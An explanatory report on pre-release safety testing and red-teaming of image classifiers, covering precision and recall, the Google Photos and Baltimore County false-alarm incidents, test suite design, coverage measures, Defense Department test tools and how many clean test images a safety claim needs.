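# Safety Testing and Red-Teaming of Image Classifiers Before Release

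## What image classifiers do and how their errors cause harm

An image classifier is a model that gives an image a score for each label in a list, such as "dog", "beach" or "handgun". Photo apps use classifiers to find pictures of beaches, websites use them to screen uploads, and security firms run them on camera footage to look for weapons. Most of their errors are trivial, like calling a donkey a dog, but a few insult people or bring armed police to them. Safety testing before release is largely a search for these harmful errors.

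### From pixels to labels

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network passes these through many layers of arithmetic. Developers train the network by running labelled images through it and adjusting the weights in that arithmetic until it makes fewer mistakes. The last layer produces one raw number, $z_i$, for each label. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) described this layer in an early Google system as in effect a linear classifier, in which each label has a single flat plane dividing a high-dimensional space and an image falls on one side or the other.

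Two formulas commonly turn the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1. Softmax, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, makes the scores of all the labels add up to 1, so one label's score can rise only if others fall. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, scores each label separately, so "beach", "dog" and "sunset" can all score high on the same photo.

The developer chooses a score threshold, the score above which the product shows a label or acts on it. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if somebody has checked, on images like those the product handles, that labels scoring 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. The developer also chooses the label vocabulary, the full list of labels the model is able or allowed to output. Google began with about 2,000 labels for its 2013 photo search and launched with the 1,100 most precise, according to Rosenberg.

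Suppose a company is building a photo-storage app (an invented one) and tries the label "gorilla" on 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show a gorilla. With the threshold at 0.5 it gets these counts, in a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | App applies "gorilla" | App does not apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shows a gorilla | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Picture shows no gorilla | 99 false positives | 9,801 true negatives |

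Precision, the share of applied labels that are correct, is 90 out of 189, or 48%. Recall, the share of gorilla pictures that get the label, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of pictures without a gorilla that get the label, is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.

More than half of the "gorilla" labels are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 1%, because photos without gorillas outnumber photos with them 99 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might leave 70 true positives and 10 false ones. Precision would rise to 88% and the false positive rate would fall to 0.1%, but recall would also fall, to 70%. Precision also depends on how common gorillas are. If only one user photo in 10,000 shows a gorilla, the same model at the same threshold will produce 70 correct labels and about 1,010 wrong ones in a million photos, a precision of around 6%.

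The matrix counts all false positives in a single cell. Of the ten that remain at the higher threshold, eight might be chimpanzees and two might be people. Severity, which is how much harm an error does, needs to be judged separately from how often the error occurs. It also can't be judged by how silly the error looks. Rosenberg observed that the 2013 system's mistakes often seemed reasonable, like those a person might make between similar-looking things, such as a goat and a dog. An error can be understandable because the shapes and colours are similar, and still be a grave insult.

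### Tagging, object recognition and face matching

The same kind of model can serve several tasks, and what counts as an error depends on the task. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang et al., 2023) defines image tagging as applying tags that describe the salient aspects of an image. The tags may name actions, expressions or social groups as well as objects, and they are usually meant for people, such as a blind user following a web page or someone searching a photo album. Object recognition aims to identify every object in the image, and its output often controls a machine, as when a semi-autonomous car brakes for an obstacle. Omitting a lamp post is therefore an error for a car's recognition system but not for a system tagging a wedding photo.

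Face matching, unlike classification, compares a face with stored faces to find the same person. Its typical error is mistaking one person for another.

Older classifiers had a fixed set of labels, and adding one meant retraining at least part of the model. General vision-language models, trained on images together with text, let whoever runs them type in any phrase as a label. In one common design, part of the model turns the image into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and another part does the same for the label. The score depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

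Test results for one list of labels therefore don't carry over to another. Say a photo of a man at a bus stop has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a man" and 0.18 with "a photo of a dog". Multiplying these by 100 (models of this kind use a similar scaling factor) and applying softmax gives "man" a score of 0.999. If a customer then adds "a photo of a thief", and its similarity is 0.26, "thief" scores 0.73 and "man" 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the product now calls the man a thief, though the model's weights haven't changed. The figures are invented, but the calculation is the usual one. Models that answer in written sentences aren't limited to a list of labels at all, and they often give no score to which a developer could apply a threshold.

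### Google Photos, 2015

Google released its Photos app in May 2015, with automatic labels for people, places and things. A couple of months later, a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a Black friend as "gorillas", according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Press reports from the time, collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 16*, add that the app had put the pictures in an album with that name. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. The app had made a tagging error, a false positive for one label. Some of the press reports blamed facial recognition, but the app had not mistaken one person for another.

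Katzman and colleagues point out that the tag and the photo are objectionable only in combination. A reviewer checking the list of labels would have had no reason to flag "gorilla", and a reviewer checking the photos would have seen two friends. Someone had to think of the combination or find it by chance, and Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such combinations in advance.

Two former employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that Google had put too few photos of Black people in the training images, which would explain the model's error. They also said Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before its public debut, which would explain why nobody at the company noticed. The paper did not name them, and they were recalling events from eight years earlier. Google's spokesman told the paper that the company had since improved its technology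 by working with experts and "diversifying our image datasets", which is consistent with their account but does not confirm it.

The number of testers can't be the whole explanation, because a thousand extra employees with few dark-skinned people in their albums would probably have missed the error too. A better overall accuracy figure wouldn't have helped much either, since two insulting labels among the invented app's 10,000 pictures change accuracy by only 0.02 of a percentage point. Scale makes this worse. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will surface.

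Google's testers reportedly caught a similar error some years later. The company's Nest home-security camera was supposed to match faces to tell whether a person on the property was familiar or a stranger. During internal testing, it also made a classification error, mistaking some Black people for animals. According to one person who worked at Google at the time, the company rushed out a fix before any customer had the product. In 2021, a customer complained of a much milder matching error, in which the system announced his mother at the door when the visitor was his mother-in-law. The account of the internal testing comes from a single unnamed source, so it is weak evidence for any particular way of testing, but it does suggest that developers can find this kind of failure before the public does.

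### A false alarm in Baltimore County, 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Maryland. He told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The officers found the bag from the Doritos he had been eating.

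The school district uses software made by Omnilert to search security-camera footage for objects that resemble firearms. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), and the account of the step between the software and the district comes from Omnilert's statement to The Banner.

| Time | Who or what | What happened |
|---|---|---|
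| By 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software | Flagged an object in Allen's hand as a possible gun |
| By 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Looked at the image, took it for a gun and sent the alert on |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | District safety staff and a police department representative | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
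| 7:23 p.m. | Police | First officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Only the top row is the model's error, which Omnilert's reviewers then repeated. The company blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, and said the picture still looked like a gun to most people. Allen said it looked like a bag of chips, and officers at the scene came to much the same view when they studied it, WMAR-2 News reported. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated, attributed the alert more to the position and angle of Allen's hand than to the bag, according to The Banner. If that is right, a test made of chip-bag photos might miss the cause of the error.

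The review that followed cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the cancellation was not communicated effectively. Fifteen people in the school system and the police department had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video, which the inspector general found could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police. Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026, and their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has settled the dispute. Sending the alerts to so many people was a choice, since nearby Charles County, Maryland, also uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team.

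The superintendent and the company both said that the system had worked as intended, and in a sense it had. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert explained that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Omnilert therefore accepts low precision to get high recall. Recall is still imperfect, and a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school is suing Omnilert over a handgun that its software allegedly failed to detect.

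The Maryland lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, which would mean a precision below 1%. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives more careful figures from the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the district required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same set of flags, 10,000 flags would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. But an alert that needed no police call is not necessarily a classification error, since some of the objects were replica weapons.

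Even taken at face value, the 99% figure is a share of alerts, so it measures precision. The false positive rate is the share of gun-free footage that triggers an alert, and it must be tiny. The students' lawyer cites 12 false positives a day. If those are alerts that got past Omnilert's reviewers, the software raised about 300 flags a day. If it examined just one frame a minute from each of the district's 7,000 cameras, it would have checked about ten million frames a day, for a false positive rate of about 0.003%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate even if nearly every alert were for something harmless.

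The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias. According to The Banner, the reason given was that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather disputes the finding. Even if the finding is correct, the reasoning is weak, because Google Photos made errors that affected Black users without being told the race of the people in its pictures. Settling the question would require comparing false alarm rates between groups of people doing similar things in front of similar cameras.

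### Evaluation, audit and red-teaming

Evaluation, audit and red-teaming are common terms for ways of checking a classifier, and people often use them loosely. An evaluation measures a model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, using a metric fixed in advance. In an audit, someone independent of the team responsible examines whether a system and the procedures around it meet a stated standard. In red-teaming, people or tools act as opponents or unlucky users in an organised, open-ended search for harmful failures.

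Google could have used an evaluation to measure how often its app gave animal labels to people with dark skin, but only if somebody had thought to test for it. Employees who try an unreleased app on their own albums are doing something close to casual red-teaming. They may find a failure that nobody had listed, though a handful of bad examples gives no reliable rate. An audit can use results from both evaluations and red-teaming, and it also covers staff and records. The inquiry in Maryland resembled an audit but took place after the harm. Investigators heard that school administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody produced an attendance log.

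## How a safety test suite is put together

A safety test suite is a fixed, versioned collection of tests, each with a named hazard and a pass criterion. It sets out which errors the testers have chosen to look for, and those are the only errors they can find. Most developers already measure the model's accuracy on a held-out test set, and a safety test suite is meant to test what that figure leaves out.

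### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

A held-out test set consists of labelled images that developers keep out of training but take from the same source as the training images. A score of 95% is good evidence that the model will be right about 95% of the time on future images from that source. The case for a safety suite depends on three further premises. A model can have a high average score and still fail on a small group of images where errors do the most harm. Products receive images from sources that the training set didn't include. Models with equal held-out accuracy can behave differently on those small groups and new sources. If these premises are true, a dangerous model can have a high held-out score, so developers have to test directly for the behaviour they want.

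A model's average score can hide poor performance on a group for whom mistakes are dangerous, and medical imaging supplied an early example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then measured the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients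 who had already been treated and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on somebody spotting the problem.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the images under one label include distinct groups that nobody has marked. They also found it in hip fractures, where a model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects about four misses.

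In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the public photo collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracy on ordinary held-out photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photos was of almost no use in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

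The copies also made different mistakes on ordinary photos. Any two disagreed on an average of 16% of the images, despite having nearly the same accuracy. A company that retrains its model the same way may therefore get similar accuracy but different errors.

Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on about 300 million images. The spread on pixelated photos was smaller, at 0.8 points. On photos with altered contrast it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.09 on ordinary photos. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and its scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Their evidence on skin conditions was weaker, because only one of the four skin-type groups they checked showed more variation than chance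 would easily explain, and they called that result exploratory.

These models are old, and their exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the argument only requires that the effect be possible, and a developer can check for it by training a few copies of a model and comparing them. Collecting the test set from the product's own users would address the problem of photos from unfamiliar sources, but not the problem of rare, grave errors, which barely change held-out accuracy wherever the photos come from.

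### From intended use to testable requirements

Building the suite starts with a written statement of what the product is for. Suppose the labeller in the invented photo app that tried out the label "gorilla" now handles 100 million photos of people a day. It is meant to let people search their own photos and to build albums automatically. The statement should also cover foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the developer doesn't want but can expect. A teenager might search a shared album for insulting words and post whatever comes up. An employer might run staff photos through the app to look for signs of drinking.

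The next step is to list hazards, the ways the product could harm someone. Past incidents and user complaints are obvious sources. The team can also pair each label with each kind of subject that appears in photos. A reviewer who imagines each label applied to a person will quickly identify "gorilla" as a hazard. With 1,100 labels and 50 kinds of subject, there are 55,000 pairs, which a team could sort through in a few weeks. This method won't find hazards that depend on more specific context, such as a normally innocent label that is an insult in one country or on a photo of a funeral.

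Then the team rates severity. The photo company might use four levels:

- **Level 1:** a nuisance, such as a donkey labelled "dog".
- **Level 2:** a slight or a misleading label that the user can easily correct.
- **Level 3:** damage to someone's reputation, or the loss of something they can't replace.
- **Level 4:** a label that dehumanises a person, or an error that puts someone in physical danger.

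An error's severity rating should depend on the setting in which it occurs. A false "handgun" label is a nuisance in a private album, but at Kenwood High School one led to officers pointing guns at a student. People from the groups likely to be harmed by an error should help rate it, because they may understand why it is insulting when the engineers do not.

The company can set stricter pass criteria for more severe hazards and not let good results at one severity level offset failures at another. If it instead ranked hazards by severity multiplied by frequency, 1,000 donkey errors a day would score 1,000 and 100 animal labels on people would score 400, so the donkey errors would come first despite being less severe.

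To test for a hazard, a team first writes it as a requirement that a model can clearly fail. "The app must not insult people" is too vague. A better requirement is "In a photo that contains a person and no animal, the released app, at its released threshold, shows no label from the animal list." This specifies the images, the configuration and the forbidden output. The team must also settle awkward cases in writing. For example, "dog" is correct if there is a dog in the background, and a person in a gorilla costume needs a separate rule.

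D'Amour and colleagues borrow the word "contract" from earlier work to mean an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can prove false. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that testers should be able to build a workable test programme around the requirement. For example, a limit of one insulting label in ten billion photos is clear, but nobody could check it before release.

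### Choosing slices and collecting images

A slice is a subset of test images that share a describable property, such as night scenes or older faces. Testers can identify some slices from the hazards. Google's 2015 error affected Black users, so the photo company will want separate results for each skin-tone group. Other slices may go unnoticed at the start, as the chest drains did, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding them.

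One way to find subgroups where the model does poorly is to have an expert list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. This gives clear results for every group on the list but no information about groups the expert didn't think of. Another way is to look through the model's errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. This takes less labelling, but it depends on the reviewer noticing each pattern, and one that appears in only a handful of images is easy to miss.

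The last method uses an algorithm to cluster the images by the numbers in the model's final layers, then compares error rates between clusters. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the cause. On limb X-rays, the same algorithm failed to separate the known subgroups.

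Later work has explained some of the difficulty. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore variation unrelated to the label. Differences in how a machine recorded the image may therefore be faint in the numbers that the clustering uses, even when they cause errors. Slicing by recorded attributes can also miss failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the groups on which medical models fail don't always match the information that developers have on file, and proposes a method for exposing subgroups when that information is missing. Photos have the same problem. A phone usually stores the time and the camera model with each picture, but not whether half of someone's face was in shadow.

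Slices can also become tangled together. If most of the test photos of dark-skinned people come from evening parties, a high error rate could be due to skin tone, dim light or both. Testers can measure this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount by which knowing one property reduces uncertainty about another. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of an open-source library for checking image collections, divides it by the smaller of the two properties' entropies (entropy is a measure of uncertainty):

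$$I_\text{norm}(A;B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\min(H(A), H(B))}$$

The value is 0 if skin tone and lighting are unrelated in the test set and 1 if one completely determines the other. Small test sets can give inflated values by chance, so a low but non-zero value isn't proof of a problem. If the value is high, the company can collect daylight photos of the people it has only photographed at night.

The company needs images from people who have agreed to this use, and it may have to stage photos of rare conditions. Labelling the images accurately is also difficult. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the "abnormal" label in the limb X-ray collection covered only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease that a radiologist could see. If one in 1,000 of the photo company's "no animal" photos actually has a dog in the background, a set of 300,000 such photos contains 300 where the test would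 count a correct answer of "dog" as a grave failure. People therefore have to check every apparent failure before drawing conclusions from the count.

### Metrics, pass criteria and the finished suite

D'Amour and colleagues describe several test designs that fit these requirements. A stratified test compares results across subsets of one test set. A shifted test measures performance on images that differ from the training images in a chosen way, such as lower light. A contrastive test changes one thing about an image and checks whether the classifier's label changes, which makes the cause of an error easier to see.

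The team sets the pass criteria before it sees any results. If it waits, there will be a strong temptation to decide that whatever the model achieved is good enough. Here is what the photo company's suite might look like, with invented figures throughout:

| Hazard | Slice | Metric | Severity | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal label on a person | Six skin-tone groups, 50,000 photos each, spread evenly over daylight, dim light and backlight | Number of photos of people, with no animal present, that get any animal label | 4 | None in 300,000 |
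| Label that accuses someone, such as "thief" or "prisoner" | People in hoods, in uniform or behind railings, by skin tone | False positive rate | 3 | At most 1 in 10,000 in every slice |
| Photo of a person put in the "junk" album, which the app offers to delete | Blurred, scanned and very dark photos of people | False positive rate of "junk" | 3 | At most 1 in 10,000 in every slice |
| Job label that depends on gender | Matched photos of men and women in the same uniform and pose | Share of pairs with different job labels | 2 | At most 1% |
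| People missing from search results | Children, older people and wheelchair users, by skin tone | Recall of "person" | 2 | At least 98% in every slice |
| One animal or object mistaken for another | Common animals and household objects | Precision | 1 | At least 90% |
| Return of an earlier failure | Photos behind past failures, with close variants | Number of repeats | As first rated | None |

Most of the criteria apply to each slice separately. Otherwise, a model could give accusing labels only to people in one skin-tone group and still pass on the overall average.

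Finding no animal labels in 300,000 test photos doesn't rule them out among 100 million photos a day, and how low a rate the test can establish depends on the sample size. The limit of 1 in 10,000 on accusing labels would still allow 10,000 of them a day if every photo resembled those in the test. The real number should be lower because the test slices are deliberately hard, but the company ought to do this calculation before it sets the limit.

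Next, the team freezes the suite by storing the images, labels, list of forbidden words, scoring code and pass criteria under one version number. It also records the exact model and threshold for each run. If the suite changes later, the team runs both versions on the same model, so that nobody mistakes an easier test for a better model. Because D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between copies of one model, the suite also has to run on the exact weights that the company will release, not on last week's copy or on a full-size model that engineers later compress to fit on a phone.

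*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), draws on its test staff's experience to warn that a project's starting metrics will turn out to be the wrong ones. This is in tension with fixing everything in advance, but a team can reconcile the two if it changes its metrics only between versions, writes down why, and never applies a new criterion to a result it has already seen.

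Regression tests, listed in the last row of the table, are tests that an earlier version failed and that the team reruns on every new version. Keeping only the original photo is a weak safeguard, since a new model may classify that photo correctly and still misclassify another from the same party. The team should also add photos of other people in the same light and pose. Many of these tests will come from red-teaming.

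### What "comprehensive" can mean

The Defense Department's guidebook states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It makes an exception for software that follows rules written by people, where standard methods still work. A tester of such software can divide the possible inputs into groups that the program treats alike and try a few from each. For example, a tax program that handles an income of 30,000 correctly will almost certainly handle 30,001 correctly too.

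Machine learning breaks this kind of inference, for five reasons that the department lists:

- **Unpredictable outputs.** Engineers can't work out from the design what the model will do in practice.
- **Sensitivity to small changes.** A correct label for one photo is weak evidence about a nearly identical one.
- **Complexity and opacity.** Testers can't read the model as they would read a program, looking for the branches that need checking.
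- **Many parameters.** A vision model may have hundreds of millions, and they generally have no straightforward meaning of their own.
- **Dependence on training data.** New training images can alter the model's behaviour on pictures that have little to do with them.

Developers change image classifiers often, so test results go out of date. Testers cannot try every possible input. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

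The department recommends bringing testers in early and using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a precisely stated property. Public descriptions of its testing differ. A web page from the same test office, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says more mildly that comprehensive testing "has become challenging". MITRE's project description, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) Joint AI Test Infrastructure*, presents the department's own tools as a suite for "comprehensive" model testing. These statements conflict only if "comprehensive" means exhaustive. If it means anything less, the word is uninformative unless someone specifies what the tests cover.

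Coverage can mean the share of listed hazards that have a test. If a photo company has listed 40 hazards and has tests for 36, its hazard coverage is 90%. This figure is the closest to what people care about, but it depends entirely on the list. A company that never thought of the classifier labeling people as animals could still report 100%. A test with 50 images also counts the same as one with 50,000.

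Testers might instead cover combinations of operating conditions. Six skin-tone groups, four age groups, five kinds of lighting, four distances and three types of camera make 1,440 combinations, so 100 photos of each would total 144,000. Testers can instead cover only every pair of conditions, which could take as few as 30 combinations, but they may then miss an error that occurs only when three conditions are combined. Neither approach covers unlisted conditions, and testers can't tell from a full grid which errors do harm.

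DataEval offers a way to look for gaps without such a list. A separate network turns each image into a vector, so that similar images lie close together, and the software flags images with too few neighbours. This can't reveal a condition that is missing altogether, because a set with no night photos contains no isolated night photo to flag. A second measure, completeness, helps a little. It compares the number of directions in which the vectors effectively vary with the total number available:

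$$\text{completeness} = \frac{e^{H}}{d}, \qquad H = -\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i$$

$d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that lies in direction $i$. If $d$ is 512 but all the variation is spread equally over 64 directions, completeness is 64/512, or 0.125. A low value suggests that the images are too alike, but it doesn't show what is missing. Both measures depend on the quality of the network that produces the vectors.

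Finally, tests might cover the model's internal units. Programmers often measure what share of a program's code their tests run, and the equivalent for a neural network is the share of its units that at least one test image activates. Testers can measure this without a list of hazards or conditions, and it can reveal parts of the network that the test images never activate. But it doesn't measure whether the output was right. The photo that Google's app labelled "gorillas" would have raised coverage as readily as one it labelled correctly. A varied set of landscapes might also activate most of the units without including a single person.

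To support a claim of comprehensive testing, developers need at least a hazard list and a grid of test conditions that outsiders can inspect and add to. Unit coverage can supplement these, but high coverage is not a reason to release a model.

### JATIC, the Defense Department's test tools

The tools that MITRE describes belong to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), written by one of the contractors, defence projects had been developing their own test tools with little assurance that these would work together. JATIC was to supply common ones. CDAO limited it to testing models, leaving out the larger systems around them, and began with image classification and object detection. Its slides from February 2024 listed eleven tools, and these are the ones closest to the work of building and running a suite:

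| Tool | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DataEval | ARiA | Measures bias, gaps and duplicates in image collections, estimates the error that no model could avoid on the data, and detects shifts between training data and data in use |
| MAITE | MIT | Gives models, datasets and metrics a common format so that the other tools can work together |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Kitware | Alters images to imitate realistic effects of sensors and conditions, to see how performance changes |
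| Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) | Kitware | Draws heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced the output |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Supplies deliberate attacks on models, and defences against them |
| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Uses a model's outputs to find likely mistakes in the labels |
| Terminus | MORSE Corp | Splits data into training and test sets without bias between subgroups |

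The 2024 slides list ARiA's and MIT's entries under earlier, generic names. Several of the tools are open source, so the photo company could use them too. DataEval could find tangled slices, and NRTK could produce darker or blurrier copies of the company's photos. The company would still have to list the hazards, rate their severity and set the pass criteria, because none of the tools measures how much worse it is to put an animal label on a person than to label a donkey "dog".

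JATIC was still active in 2026, though apparently with a narrower core. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, a guide online that year, covers DataEval, NRTK and XAITK, along with software for storing results and running jobs. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes are to continue without interruption, but its account of the announcement doesn't mention JATIC.

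The department has meanwhile turned its attention to broader tests. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the department wanted a single system for testing any contractor's AI, including how well people and AI work together. Having the tools doesn't guarantee that projects will use them. A Pentagon board can now waive testing requirements that aren't set by law, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks.

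### How a suite decays

A frozen suite becomes less informative with age. One cause is leakage, which happens when test images get into the training data. An engineer may copy the wrong folder, or a supplier may sell the company training photos that are already in the test set. If the model has memorised the right answers for 30% of the test photos and fails on one in 1,000 of the rest, the measured failure rate will be 0.7 in 1,000. Searching for near-duplicates between the two sets catches some leaked images. Photos in regression tests are especially likely to leak, because the natural way to fix a failure is to train on the photo that caused it, so the team needs to keep some similar photos back for testing.

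Keeping the images away from developers altogether is a stronger protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has set up a testbed that evaluates models on data the organisers keep hidden from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

Tuning a model to the tests also makes its measured failure rate too low, even if no test image leaks into the training data. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 2% on some slice, and tests them all on 500 photos from that slice. The average version will fail on ten photos. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically fail on about five, and the team will release it believing that its failure rate is 1%. Testing the chosen version on photos that weren't used to choose it would correct the figure. CDAO's staff advise projects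 to save some data for later, because they will almost certainly get the first split between training and test data wrong. The photo company could set aside a third of its photos, use them only for the final check before a release, and replace them once they have influenced a decision.

Changing the label vocabulary can make a test pass even though the model still makes the error the test was meant to catch. When Google stopped its app from using the label "gorilla", any test that counted "gorilla" labels would have returned zero, whether or not the model still confused the images. The same confusion could have appeared as "ape" or "monkey". If the photo company adds the label "orangutan" but nobody adds it to the list of animal labels, the app could put it on a person's photo and still pass the suite's most serious test. Testers therefore need to review the forbidden lists after every vocabulary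 change. They also need to rerun the full suite, because a new label can shift the scores of the old ones.

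## How many images a safety claim needs

Suppose the photo company has run the first 30,000 photos of its suite's most serious test, and the app has not labeled any person as an animal. The measured failure rate is zero, but the company wants to know the true rate, the share of failures among all photos of this kind the app will ever handle. A sample can only narrow the true rate to a range.

A 95% confidence interval for an error rate is a range that testers calculate from their results. If they repeated the whole test many times on fresh photos and calculated a range each time, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Only the top of the range matters for a safety claim, so testers usually calculate a one-sided interval, which runs from zero to an upper bound.

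### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the photos are independent of one another, the chance that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Kaur builds on it in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) to judge safety tests of AI models. The rule slightly overstates the upper bound for tiny samples. For ten trials without a false match, slides from NIST (2015) give an exact bound of 26%, compared with 30% from the rule.

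The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 0 ± 0 when a test finds no failures, which would imply that the company's app never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns medical researchers that such approximations don't apply when nobody has seen an adverse event.

Here is what clean tests of different sizes mean for an app that handles 100 million photos of people a day:

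| Photos tested, no failures | 95% upper bound | Errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

So the classifier could still produce 10,000 grave insults a day even though the company tested it on 30,000 photos without one. If the photos come in equal numbers from ten countries, each country has only 3,000 and a bound of 1 in 1,000. The full suite of 300,000 photos gives a lower overall bound, but each of its six skin-tone groups has 50,000 photos and a bound of about 1 in 17,000.

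Supporting a claim of no more than ten errors a day would take about 30 million tests without an error. Checking the results would be manageable, since people would only need to look at photos that received an animal label. Finding the photos would be harder, because they would have to be independent and typical of what users upload.

A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the company requires no failures in 30,000 photos, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, will pass only 22% of the time. A model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 will pass 74% of the time. The company can allow a failure or two if it tests more photos. One failure in about 47,400 photos gives the same bound of 1 in 10,000, as do two failures in about 63,000.

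Measuring a failure rate takes more images than showing that it is low. A biometric testing standard from BSI (2006) lists a "rule of 30" alongside the rule of three. With $k$ observed failures, the 90% margin of error is about $1.645/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so 30 failures are enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, observing 30 failures takes about 300,000 images.

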